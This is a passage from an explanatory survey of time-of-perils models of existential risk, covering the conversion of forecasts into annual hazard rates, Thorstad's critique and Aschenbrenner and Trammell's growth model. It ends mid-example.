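# Time-of-perils models of existential risk and how their parameters are estimated from expert forecasts

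## Annual risk, cumulative probability and the idea of a dangerous period

A time-of-perils model assumes that the annual risk of a global catastrophe is unusually high during a limited period and lower before and after it. Philosophers use such models to ask how much protecting humanity from extinction is worth, and economists use them to weigh the benefits of new technology against its dangers. The numbers come mostly from expert judgment, since there are no past human extinctions to count. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, specialists and practised forecasters gave probabilities that various disasters would happen by 2100, and the economist Matt Clancy later converted some of their answers into yearly rates for a model of science and engineered pandemics. Most of the difficulty lies in this conversion, because a model needs a risk for every year and each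 forecast is a single percentage covering several decades.

The central term is existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes both definitions. Extinction is the obvious example. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also qualify, but a disaster that killed most people would not if the survivors eventually recovered. Philosophers do not all agree on this wording. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Greaves, considers whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value, and the choice affects what forecasters are estimating.

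Human extinction is a narrower event and is hard to bring about. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone everywhere people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. "Catastrophe" on its own usually refers to a death toll, which the tournament set at more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that the Black Death may have killed one person in ten worldwide, but he did not think it had put the species at risk. The rate of catastrophes therefore cannot be used as the rate of extinction.

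### Annual rates and cumulative probabilities

The hazard rate, or annual rate, *h*, is the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability, *P*, is the probability that it happens at any time before a stated date. The survival probability is the rest, 1 − *P*. To survive *n* years humanity has to get through the first year, then the second, and so on, so with a constant annual rate the survival probability is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. This gives

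P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

and, solved for the annual rate,

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The probability of survival is then 5/6, and its hundredth root is 0.99818, so the equivalent constant annual risk is about 0.18%, or 1 in 550. Dividing 1/6 by 100 gives 0.167%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has come earlier. This error is small for small probabilities but grows as the probability rises. A 95% chance over a century is equivalent to 2.95% a year, whereas dividing by 100 gives 0.95%.

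Even a small annual risk of extinction makes long-term survival unlikely if it stays constant. The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, a report for the British government, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, calculates that at this rate humanity would have roughly a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. Ord's rate is nearly twice as high. If it held for a thousand years, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving them. If it had applied throughout the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, the species would have had less than a 1 in 10^158 chance of surviving until now. Anyone who accepts a figure like Ord's for this century therefore has to think that the risk used to be far lower and,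 if they also expect a long future, that it will fall again.

### From Sagan to *The Precipice*

The term "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a progression common to many planets, in which intelligent beings discover science, quickly acquire the means to alter their world, and then either limit how they use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils" or perish. He thought humanity was now in such a period, which he took to span a few centuries. His reasons included nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases and the recent combination of biological warfare with molecular biology.

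Sagan was partly arguing with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated humanity's future from its age alone, assuming that nobody should expect to live at a special time. Gott's limits were 12 years and 8 million years. Sagan's reply was in effect a time-of-perils model without numbers. He argued that the present is special because a species can now, for the first time, destroy itself or settle somewhere else. This makes its short-term prospects worse than Gott calculated and its long-term prospects better, if it survives.

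The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that humanity, if it acts wisely, "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill (2020) collects these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and observes that Parfit asserted the claim in his written work without arguing for it. Ord, who made the case at length, dates the start of the dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, to the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and expects it to last no more than a few centuries. He argues, crediting Sagan, that the period is dangerous because humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom.

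Ord's 1 in 6 gave the idea a number that people could put into a model, and they have relied on it heavily. MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, predicted this reliance in the year Ord's book came out, and gave reasons for caution about all such figures. There are no past extinctions to learn from, many estimates are little more than quick guesses, and it is often unclear what event they refer to. The people who make them also tend to be already worried about the subject. A constant risk of 0.18% a year simplifies the arithmetic, but in Ord's own account the risk varies within the period. Reviewing the years since his book, Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

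Why should the period end at all? The most compact answer comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment of September 2022 that the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reproduces. Shulman thinks it quite likely that the annual risk approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long, and he gives seven reasons:

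- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilization will do the same against biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter.
- Local production will shorten supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive a disaster on any one world.
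- AI systems that share human aims will block those that do not.
- Technology will make policies stable, for example through AI systems that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction indefinitely.

Shulman was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, which had called a fall to zero after the Precipice unrealistic. Another reader doubted the sixth reason in particular and thought that hostile AI systems alone might leave a risk of 1 to 5% per century. Shulman answered that law-abiding systems would vastly outnumber a newly made rogue one, which would find no spare resources to grow. Setting aside exotic possibilities, he estimated the lasting risk at something like 1 in a million per century.

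All seven reasons are conjectures about technology that does not exist yet, and none includes a date, but Shulman does not need to be certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk drops to practically zero at once and a 50% chance that it stays at 1 in 6 per century permanently. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 58%, against 16% if the high rate were certain. The implied risk also falls from 8.3% in the first century to 2.7% in the tenth, although the risk does not decline after the start in either scenario. Humanity is more likely to reach the tenth century in the safe scenario, so survival is evidence for that scenario. Someone who is unsure whether the danger will last should therefore expect the average risk to fall.

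### The model as a step function

In its simplest form the model has an annual rate that takes one of three values:

| Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Before the onset year t₁ | h₀ |
| From t₁ until the end of the period, t₂ | h₁ |
| After t₂ | h₂ |

The modeller has to supply the level before, the onset, the level during, and the end together with the level after. The chance of surviving from year 0 to some year *T* after the end is the product of the three stretches:

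(1 − h₀)^t₁ × (1 − h₁)^(t₂ − t₁) × (1 − h₂)^(T − t₂).

The case for prioritising extinction risk this century depends on h₂ as well as h₁. MacAskill explains why the word "unusually" matters in the claim that ours is a time of unusually high risk. If h₂ is higher than h₁, later centuries may be more important than this one. If h₂ equals h₁, humanity has no very long future to protect, which removes much of the case for giving extinction risk special priority.

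In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of the species, rather than forecasts, as evidence about h₀. If extinction from natural causes has a constant annual rate μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt), the continuous version of the formula above. At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard higher rates as all but excluded. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but not excluded. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago tightens this second bound to 1 in 870,000. Per century, the three bounds are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700.

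Only the descendants of survivors can ask the question, so a long record could be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step that a species must pass before it can study its own past. If that step can happen by chance at any time, the correction less than doubles the bounds. This is because, under a very high extinction rate, the few lineages that reached science would mostly have reached it early, so their scholars would see a short history. The bounds fail only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible. They also cite estimates for mammals in general, the highest of which is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well inside the bounds drawn from *Homo sapiens* alone.

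The result covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. If the rate varied in the past, the survival record bounds only its average. Suppose a dozen centuries scattered across 200,000 years had each been as dangerous as Ord estimates this one to be, and the rest had been nearly free of risk. Humanity would still have had a better than one in ten chance of surviving. The record therefore supports a low h₀ as a long-run average, but it cannot show that the present dangerous period is the first.

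Even so, Ord's 0.18% a year is about 160 times the bound of 1 in 87,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for the model, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe and the bound covers only extinction. If extinction made up only a tenth of his 1 in 6, the ratio would still be about 15.

### One forecast, many models

Forecasts have to supply most of the rest, and here the trouble starts. Take a forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years and offers no other number. For simplicity, let the risk before the onset be zero. Both of the following windows match the forecast exactly:

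| | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Year 0 | Year 60 |
| Years of high risk before year 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Annual rate during the period | 0.18% | 0.45% |
| Cumulative probability by year 50 | 8.7% | 0% |
| Cumulative probability by year 100 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Cumulative probability by year 200, if the period lasts that long | 30.6% | 47.2% |

In Window A the danger has already begun and is fairly mild. Window B allows sixty years to prepare before the danger begins, but the annual risk is then two and a half times as high as in A. A policy that brings the onset forward by a year would cause far more deaths in B than in A, yet both windows fit the forecast, which fixes only the total risk. For small rates, any annual risk and window length in years are consistent with the forecast if their product is about 0.18.

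Suppose the same forecaster also gives 5% by year 50. If the rate is constant once the period has begun, it must be about 0.26% a year to account for the risk in the second half of the century, and the 5% then implies an onset near year 30. The two forecasts determine both the rate and the onset only because the modeller has assumed a level of risk before the onset, a single abrupt step and a period that lasts at least to year 100. A gradual rise could fit the same two forecasts. Forecasts for more dates before year 100 would not show when the period ends, so t₂ and h₂ have to come from arguments like Shulman's or from assumption.

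## A high-risk period followed by a low-risk future: Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad

The philosophers who first modeled the time of perils mathematically wanted to know how much good it does to make extinction less likely. Their answer depends heavily on what happens after the dangerous period. Thorstad (2022) worked through the standard model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* and credited its starting point to unpublished manuscripts by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

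### The constant-risk model

Suppose that every century of human existence is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same probability *r* of extinction. Humanity collects *v* for a century only if it survives that century, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

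At a risk of 20% per century the whole future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it collects v for this century and then faces the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r, which makes v/r altogether. The action is therefore worth

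fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth only a tenth as much, because humanity faces the same 20% risk in every later century.

Thorstad aimed this result at people who believe both that the risk this century is very high, say 20% ("existential risk pessimism"), and that the best available ways of reducing it have astronomical value. In the constant-risk model, the first belief does not support the second, since even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of v. With eight billion people alive, that is less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

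Under some obvious changes to the model, reducing risk is worth less the higher the risk is, which makes matters worse for the pessimist. If an action removes a fixed number of percentage points, each point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when it is 20%. Even an action that lowers the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v at a risk of 20%. Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but the increase is much larger at the low levels of risk that optimists expect. When value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and 49,950v at 0.2%.

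*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that very advanced technology might create enormous welfare in a short time, which would make the stakes immense even if humanity is doomed in the long run. Welfare would have to grow very fast for this to hold, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries. Even cubic growth raises the value of the 10% cut to no more than about 60v.

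### Adding an end to the danger

Thorstad considers the time of perils the most promising amendment. In this model, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then, if humanity survives them, falls to a lower level *rl* forever. By the same sum as before, the safe future is worth *v*(1 − *rl*)/*rl* when it begins.

Cutting this century's risk by f again adds fr to the chance of surviving it. Those who survive collect v for this century, then v(1 − r) in expectation for the next, and so on through the N dangerous centuries, which adds up to v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r. They also have a (1 − r)^(N−1) chance of getting through the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries to the safe future. Multiplying everything by fr gives the value of the action:

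fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − rl)/rl.

The first term is always less than fv, so any astronomical value must come from the second term. The table shows the total, in multiples of fv, for a risk of 20% during the period.

| Length of the period, N | Chance of reaching the safe future | Value if rl = 1% per century | Value if rl = 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 | 1,600 |
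| 10 centuries | 11% | 3.6 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 1.3 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 0.0014% | 1.0 | 1.04 |

If the high-risk period lasts fifty centuries, the result is practically the same as in the constant-risk model, however safe the world is afterwards. Thorstad's examples use a 10% cut, which is worth 160 centuries of human life in the best case shown here. He gives this figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 160 centuries for 0.01% and 16 centuries for 0.1%.

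*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), a later version of the argument, adds an analogy. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life afterwards, should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If the daily risk lasts all year, their chance of surviving the year is less than one in 10^35 whatever they do, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

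The analogy also shows when pessimism helps the case for reducing risk. For a given f, the second term of the formula is largest when r equals 1/N. Raising r from 2% to 20% makes that term eight times as large if the period lasts two centuries, but cuts it by almost four-fifths if the period lasts twenty. *High risk, low reward* concludes that pessimism hinders the case for reducing existential risk, but in this model that holds only for long periods, which at a risk of 20% means longer than five centuries.

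### Does the risk have to fall?

The case for astronomical value therefore requires a short period of high risk and a very low risk afterwards. Going from 20% to 0.01% per century is a two-thousandfold drop. Thorstad points out that pessimists think the risk is high mainly because technology has given humanity new means of destroying itself. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to argue that humanity will soon learn to manage such dangers, and Thorstad examines three arguments for this.

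The first is Sagan's and Ord's hope that wisdom will catch up with power. Thorstad finds it short on detail and tries to supply some. One of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire is unity, and a united humanity would care about everyone's safety instead of each nation caring about its own. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people such a government cares about by at most twenty, far short of the required factor of two thousand. The comparison is rough, because a twentyfold increase in the reasons to reduce a risk need not reduce it twentyfold. A global ban that no single country could enforce might reduce it by much more. The argument shows only that unity would not obviously reduce risk enough.

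The second argument is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. Most of the total comes from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either. Distances of many light-years might give some warning, but settling other star systems would take many millennia, and the high-risk period has to be short. The third argument, which Thorstad ranks among the best, is that richer societies will eventually buy enough safety. It rests on a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

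In a footnote he mentions a fourth, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He leaves it out, saying that the subject is too difficult for one paper. This is a large omission, since two of Shulman's seven reasons for expecting the risk to fall depend on AI systems.

The 2022 paper calls the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false" in its abstract, but says in its conclusion that the three arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. The 2023 version says that the hypothesis is not well supported. This later wording fits the evidence better, because gaps in three arguments for a hypothesis leave it unproven, and an unproven hypothesis can still deserve a probability of a few per cent.

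### A small credence may be enough

Even a small credence in a low-risk future can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk now. If someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives the remaining 1% to two centuries at that risk followed by 0.01% per century, the expected value of cutting this century's risk is 0.99 × fv + 0.01 × 1,600fv, or about 17fv. The scenario given 1% credence contributes 94% of that value. With Shulman's estimate of one in a million per century for the lasting risk, a credence of 1 in 10,000 also gives about 17fv.

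*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who denies that the credence has to be small. He thinks the distant future is so uncertain that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. A 10% chance of surviving that long would make the future worth at least a million centuries like this one. Cutting a 20% risk this century would then be worth at least 250,000fv.

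The same averaging gives a reason not to rely on a single estimate of constant risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's estimate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. If the two rates are equally credible, the average expected lifetime is 5,500 years. This corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018% a year, which is much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

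The arithmetic in this reply to Thorstad is correct, and nothing in his three rebuttals would justify a credence far below 1%. But the reply does not show that the risk will fall, and its result depends almost entirely on a probability for which there is very little evidence. Readers who distrust large conclusions drawn from small probabilities will distrust this one for the same reason.

### Twenty scenarios and the choice of floor

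The two-level model allows only one later level of risk, so it leaves out many possible futures. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in yearly steps and let risk and value differ from year to year. The value of the future is then the sum of each year's value multiplied by the probability of surviving through that year. The report keeps the assumptions that extinction ends all value and that an action removes a fraction of the risk. It also allows the action's effect to last for any number of years, and calls this duration persistence.

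In one worked example, the annual existential risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years, or 20% over the century, and 0.01% after that. If the world lasts at most 10,000 years, halving the risk for the next five years is worth about 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

The main results combine four risk paths with five value paths. One risk path has two "great filters", which are dangerous periods separated by a safer one, while the ordinary time of perils has a single filter. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, again measured in years of the present world.

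| Growth of value | Constant risk | Time of perils | Two filters | Decaying risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 0.0073 | 0.0005 |
| Linear | 0.0027 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.0031 |
| Quadratic | 0.025 | 182 | 147 | 0.033 |
| Cubic | 0.34 | 54,600 | 44,100 | 0.56 |
| Logistic (fast growth up to a ceiling) | 180 | 8,620 | 6,990 | 203 |

The top left entry is the fv of the constant-risk model, counted once for each of the five years, which comes to about four hours. A time of perils raises it to about three days. With cubic growth, the same action is worth 54,600 years, roughly six million times as much as with no growth. (The report's summary gives 11 million, which does not match its results.) A second dangerous period reduces the value by less than a fifth, so in this model how value grows matters much more than whether the danger returns once.

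The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. In a time of perils without growth, an effect lasting fifty years is worth ten times as much as one lasting five, but an effect lasting five hundred years is worth only a little more than twice as much as one lasting fifty. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions lower the risk for more than fifty years.

All twenty values are finite, and he proves that they must be if the risk never falls towards zero and value does not grow exponentially forever. A reader commenting on *How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' shorter version of the report, asked how the assumption about risk could be right. The accompanying program sets the lowest risk at 0.0001 per year, which makes the chance of surviving another million years after the dangers have passed about 10^−43. The reader thought this practically assumes that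 a long-lived advanced civilization is impossible.

The lowest later risk in Thorstad's calculations is also 0.0001, but per century, which gives a 37% chance of surviving a million years. The program's floor of 0.0001 per year is about 1% per century, the highest later risk he considers. In the worked example, without the limit of 10,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth about 45 years of the present world if the later risk is 0.01% per year, and about 4,500 years if it is 0.01% per century. Copying the number from one model into the other without converting the unit would therefore cause an error of a factor of a hundred.

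Muñoz Morán replied that nobody should anchor on the default values. He wrote that a much lower floor might be more realistic, but that he had no strong intuition about how the risk would change over centuries or millennia, and that it could also rise.

The reader suggested treating the lasting risk as unknown and learning about it from survival. If every constant risk between 0 and 100% per century is equally likely at the start, the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/4 in the third if it survives the second. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(n + 1). The sum of these chances is infinite, so the expected length of the future is infinite too, even though this approach looks more sensible than a fixed floor. If the unknown risk already applies to this century, cutting this century's risk by f is still worth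 only fv, because that is its value at every level of constant risk. But if the unknown risk begins only after a time of perils, the safe future has infinite expected value, and so does any cut in the risk during the perils. Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities post concluded more generally that even if the risk always has a positive floor, uncertainty about how low that floor is can make the expected value infinite.

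### Where r, N and rl come from

Only one of the three numbers in the two-level model, r, is supported by published estimates. Thorstad supports his value of 20% with Ord's 1 in 6, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50%, and a median of 19% from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. These estimates are for different events. Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, Rees the collapse of civilization by 2100, and the conference participants human extinction by 2100. The estimates are similar enough to justify a round number for an illustration, but not to fix r precisely.

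The length of the high-risk period, N, and the later risk, rl, are assumed values. Thorstad tries periods from two to fifty centuries and later risks from 1% to 0.01% to see how they affect the results. Muñoz Morán chooses the later risk in his worked example "for no particular reason". Shulman's figure of one in a million is an informed guess. Forecasters are not asked to estimate rl, and their answers could not be scored within their lifetimes.

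Yet rl matters far more than r when the period is short. With a period of two centuries and rl at 0.01%, raising r from 1 in 6 to 50%, the full range of the three published estimates, changes the value of reducing this century's risk by a factor of 1.8. With r at 20%, lowering rl from 1% to one in a million changes that value by a factor of about 10,000.

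## A dangerous period produced by economic growth: Aschenbrenner and Trammell

The two-level model takes the length of the dangerous period and the risk after it as given. In *Existential risk and growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), then at Columbia University, tried to derive both from how a society divides its resources between consumption and safety. He found that the risk of catastrophe can rise and then fall as an economy grows. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve. Pollution is the usual example, since it tends to rise with early industrialisation and fall once people are rich enough to care about clean air. The economist Philip Trammell later joined the project, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in a simpler form in a paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*.

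### The hazard function

In an early draft, Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gave the annual rate of existential catastrophe as

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β).

Here C is the world's total consumption and H is its total stock of safety goods, which range from pollution control to laboratory protection and arms treaties. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and δ̄ sets the overall level. If C and H both grow by 1%, the risk changes by about ε − β per cent. When β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even if the share of resources going to safety never changes. When ε is larger, the risk grows without limit if that share stays fixed, so humanity can survive only by raising it. Aschenbrenner found the inverted U when ε is moderately larger than β. If ε is much larger and the returns to research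 diminish rapidly, a catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

The 2024 version replaces safety goods with a single policy choice. Technology, A, is the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. Consumption is therefore C = Ax, and the annual rate is

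δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The condition α > 0 means that better technology raises the risk if policy stays the same, which is the pessimist's main point. The condition β > 1 gives safety efforts diminishing returns. The condition β > α means that a society can reduce the risk by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the risk, but holding consumption steady halves x, which divides the risk by four. The net effect is to halve the risk.

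### Why a richer society buys more safety

In the model, a planner chooses x to maximise expected welfare, discounting the future. The choice depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, someone who consumes four times as much gets an eighth as much welfare from an extra dollar, and half as much from an extra 1% of consumption. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because there is more to enjoy in it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set present consumption at about nine times the level at which life is barely worth living, which makes a year of life worth about four times a year's consumption. If consumption were a hundred times that barely-worth-living level, a year of life would be worth eighteen times a year's consumption.

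The planner gives up consumption until the last 1% given up reduces welfare as much as the resulting drop in risk raises it. In a poor society, even the first sacrifice would reduce welfare on balance, so x stays at 1 and the risk rises with technology. Above a certain level of wealth, sacrifices become worthwhile and x begins to fall. A planner with any positive discount rate eventually makes this shift, so it doesn't require special concern for distant generations.

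There is some evidence that rich countries behave this way. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. He describes this evidence as correlational. It also mostly concerns people's own health and safety, and people who will pay for that may not be willing to pay for humanity's survival. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million, roughly a millionth of its output, specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation.

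### How fast the risk has to fall

The chance that humanity never suffers a man-made catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the annual rate of such catastrophes added up over all future time. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain. X can be infinite even if the rate keeps falling, for example if it is proportional to 1/t.

The planner's rule determines how fast the rate falls. Once x is below 1, the annual rate multiplied by the value of the future has to keep pace with the welfare from an extra 1% of consumption, which is C^(1−γ). If γ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling while the extra 1% is worth less and less, so the rate falls exponentially and X is finite. If γ equals 1, the rate falls only like 1/t, and if γ is below 1 it settles at a constant level. Given β > α, the probability of catastrophe over all time therefore stays below one only if γ is greater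 than 1. In that case the annual rate eventually falls each year by the fraction

g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that begins in 1949.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology, g | 2% a year | Central macroeconomic estimate |
| Discount rate, ρ | 2% a year | Central macroeconomic estimate |
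| Declining value of consumption, γ | 1.5 | Central macroeconomic estimate |
| Effect of technology on risk, α | 1 | Chosen for a clear illustration |
| Effect of safety on risk, β | 2 | Chosen for a clear illustration |
| Scale of the risk, δ̄ | 0.00012 | Chosen to give Stern's 0.1% a year today |

The annual rate of existential catastrophe peaks at about 0.18% around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onward is about 65%. After the peak, the rate falls slowly, by 0.4% a year in the long run. Solving the model with these values shows that the rate returns to its 2024 level only around 2150 and reaches 1% per century, the highest later risk that Thorstad considered, only around 2700. The dangerous period is therefore much longer than the two or so centuries that give the highest values in Thorstad's model. Humanity still has a good chance of a very long future, because even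 the peak rate is equivalent to only 16% per century and the rate keeps falling.

In the simulation, nobody sacrifices anything for safety until the risk peaks, which is plainly unrealistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a small change to the hazard function would let safety spending begin while the risk is still rising, without affecting the long-run results.

### Why faster growth can lower total risk

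Each level of technology has its own annual rate, and X is the sum of each level's rate multiplied by the time spent there. Faster growth brings the dangerous levels sooner, which raises the annual risk for a while, but humanity spends less time at each one. Humanity also gets rich sooner, so "ultimately we will begin the decline in risk sooner" (Aschenbrenner, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk*, 2020). The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety now.

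In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward in 2024 immediately raises the annual rate of catastrophe by 22%. But humanity also skips a decade in which it would have faced a 1.1% risk, so its chance of long-term survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. A permanent halt has a much larger effect, because it fixes the annual rate at about 0.1%, which makes catastrophe inevitable eventually. With the same parameters, however, the cumulative risk under a halt stays below the risk under continued growth for about 270 years, so someone who cared only about the next two centuries would prefer the halt.

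The argument requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, like 1/(1 + t)², while dangerous technology grows like (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Conversely, slowing only the dangerous technology can greatly reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that can delay more capable systems while it continues safety research. In one scenario, this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, although the inputs are one forecasting group's judgments. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that people can learn how dangerous a technology is by waiting, while they can still stop.

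The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place, faster progress only brings the experiments forward without changing the total risk. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Safety policy can offset this when one measure, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, covers many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, therefore claim only that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from this version in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the best rate may be finite but remains positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

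### Is safety effective enough, and will anyone buy it?

Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model explains why safety research would lower the risk but not why it would do so fast enough for humanity to survive. The model's result depends on that speed. *Summary*, a short account of *High risk, low reward*, adds the objection that the model attributes the risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, there is no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

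Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. In the new hazard function, technology raises risk directly, which answers much of the objection about consumption. But β > α is still an assumption. They defend it by saying that otherwise humanity could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, so the speed of growth would not affect its prospects. This may be a good reason to plan as if β > α, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

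The assumption of a planner is just as questionable. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. International rivalry has been both severe and lasting, so the lack of coordination seems to me the most serious objection to the model.

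### Racing to safety

Clancy applies the same reasoning to biology. If science first makes engineered pandemics possible and later provides defences against them, faster science makes the dangerous period both start and end sooner, and so shortens it. He cites research funding after the AIDS epidemic and bioterrorism fears, and clinical trials for covid-19, as evidence that science responds to new dangers. He also draws on the tournament's forecasts, which imply a lower annual rate of engineered pandemics after 2050.

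The historical cases show that money and researchers move quickly towards a new threat, but they are weaker evidence that the threat then shrinks. Moreover, AIDS and covid-19 had killed many people before most of the research began, and an engineered pathogen capable of causing extinction might not leave time for such a response. The bioterrorism case supports the argument better, because fear of future attacks drove much of the funding.

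Whether acceleration shortens the period also depends on what ends it. Suppose that at the normal pace of science the danger would last from year 15 to year 55, with an annual risk of 0.1%.
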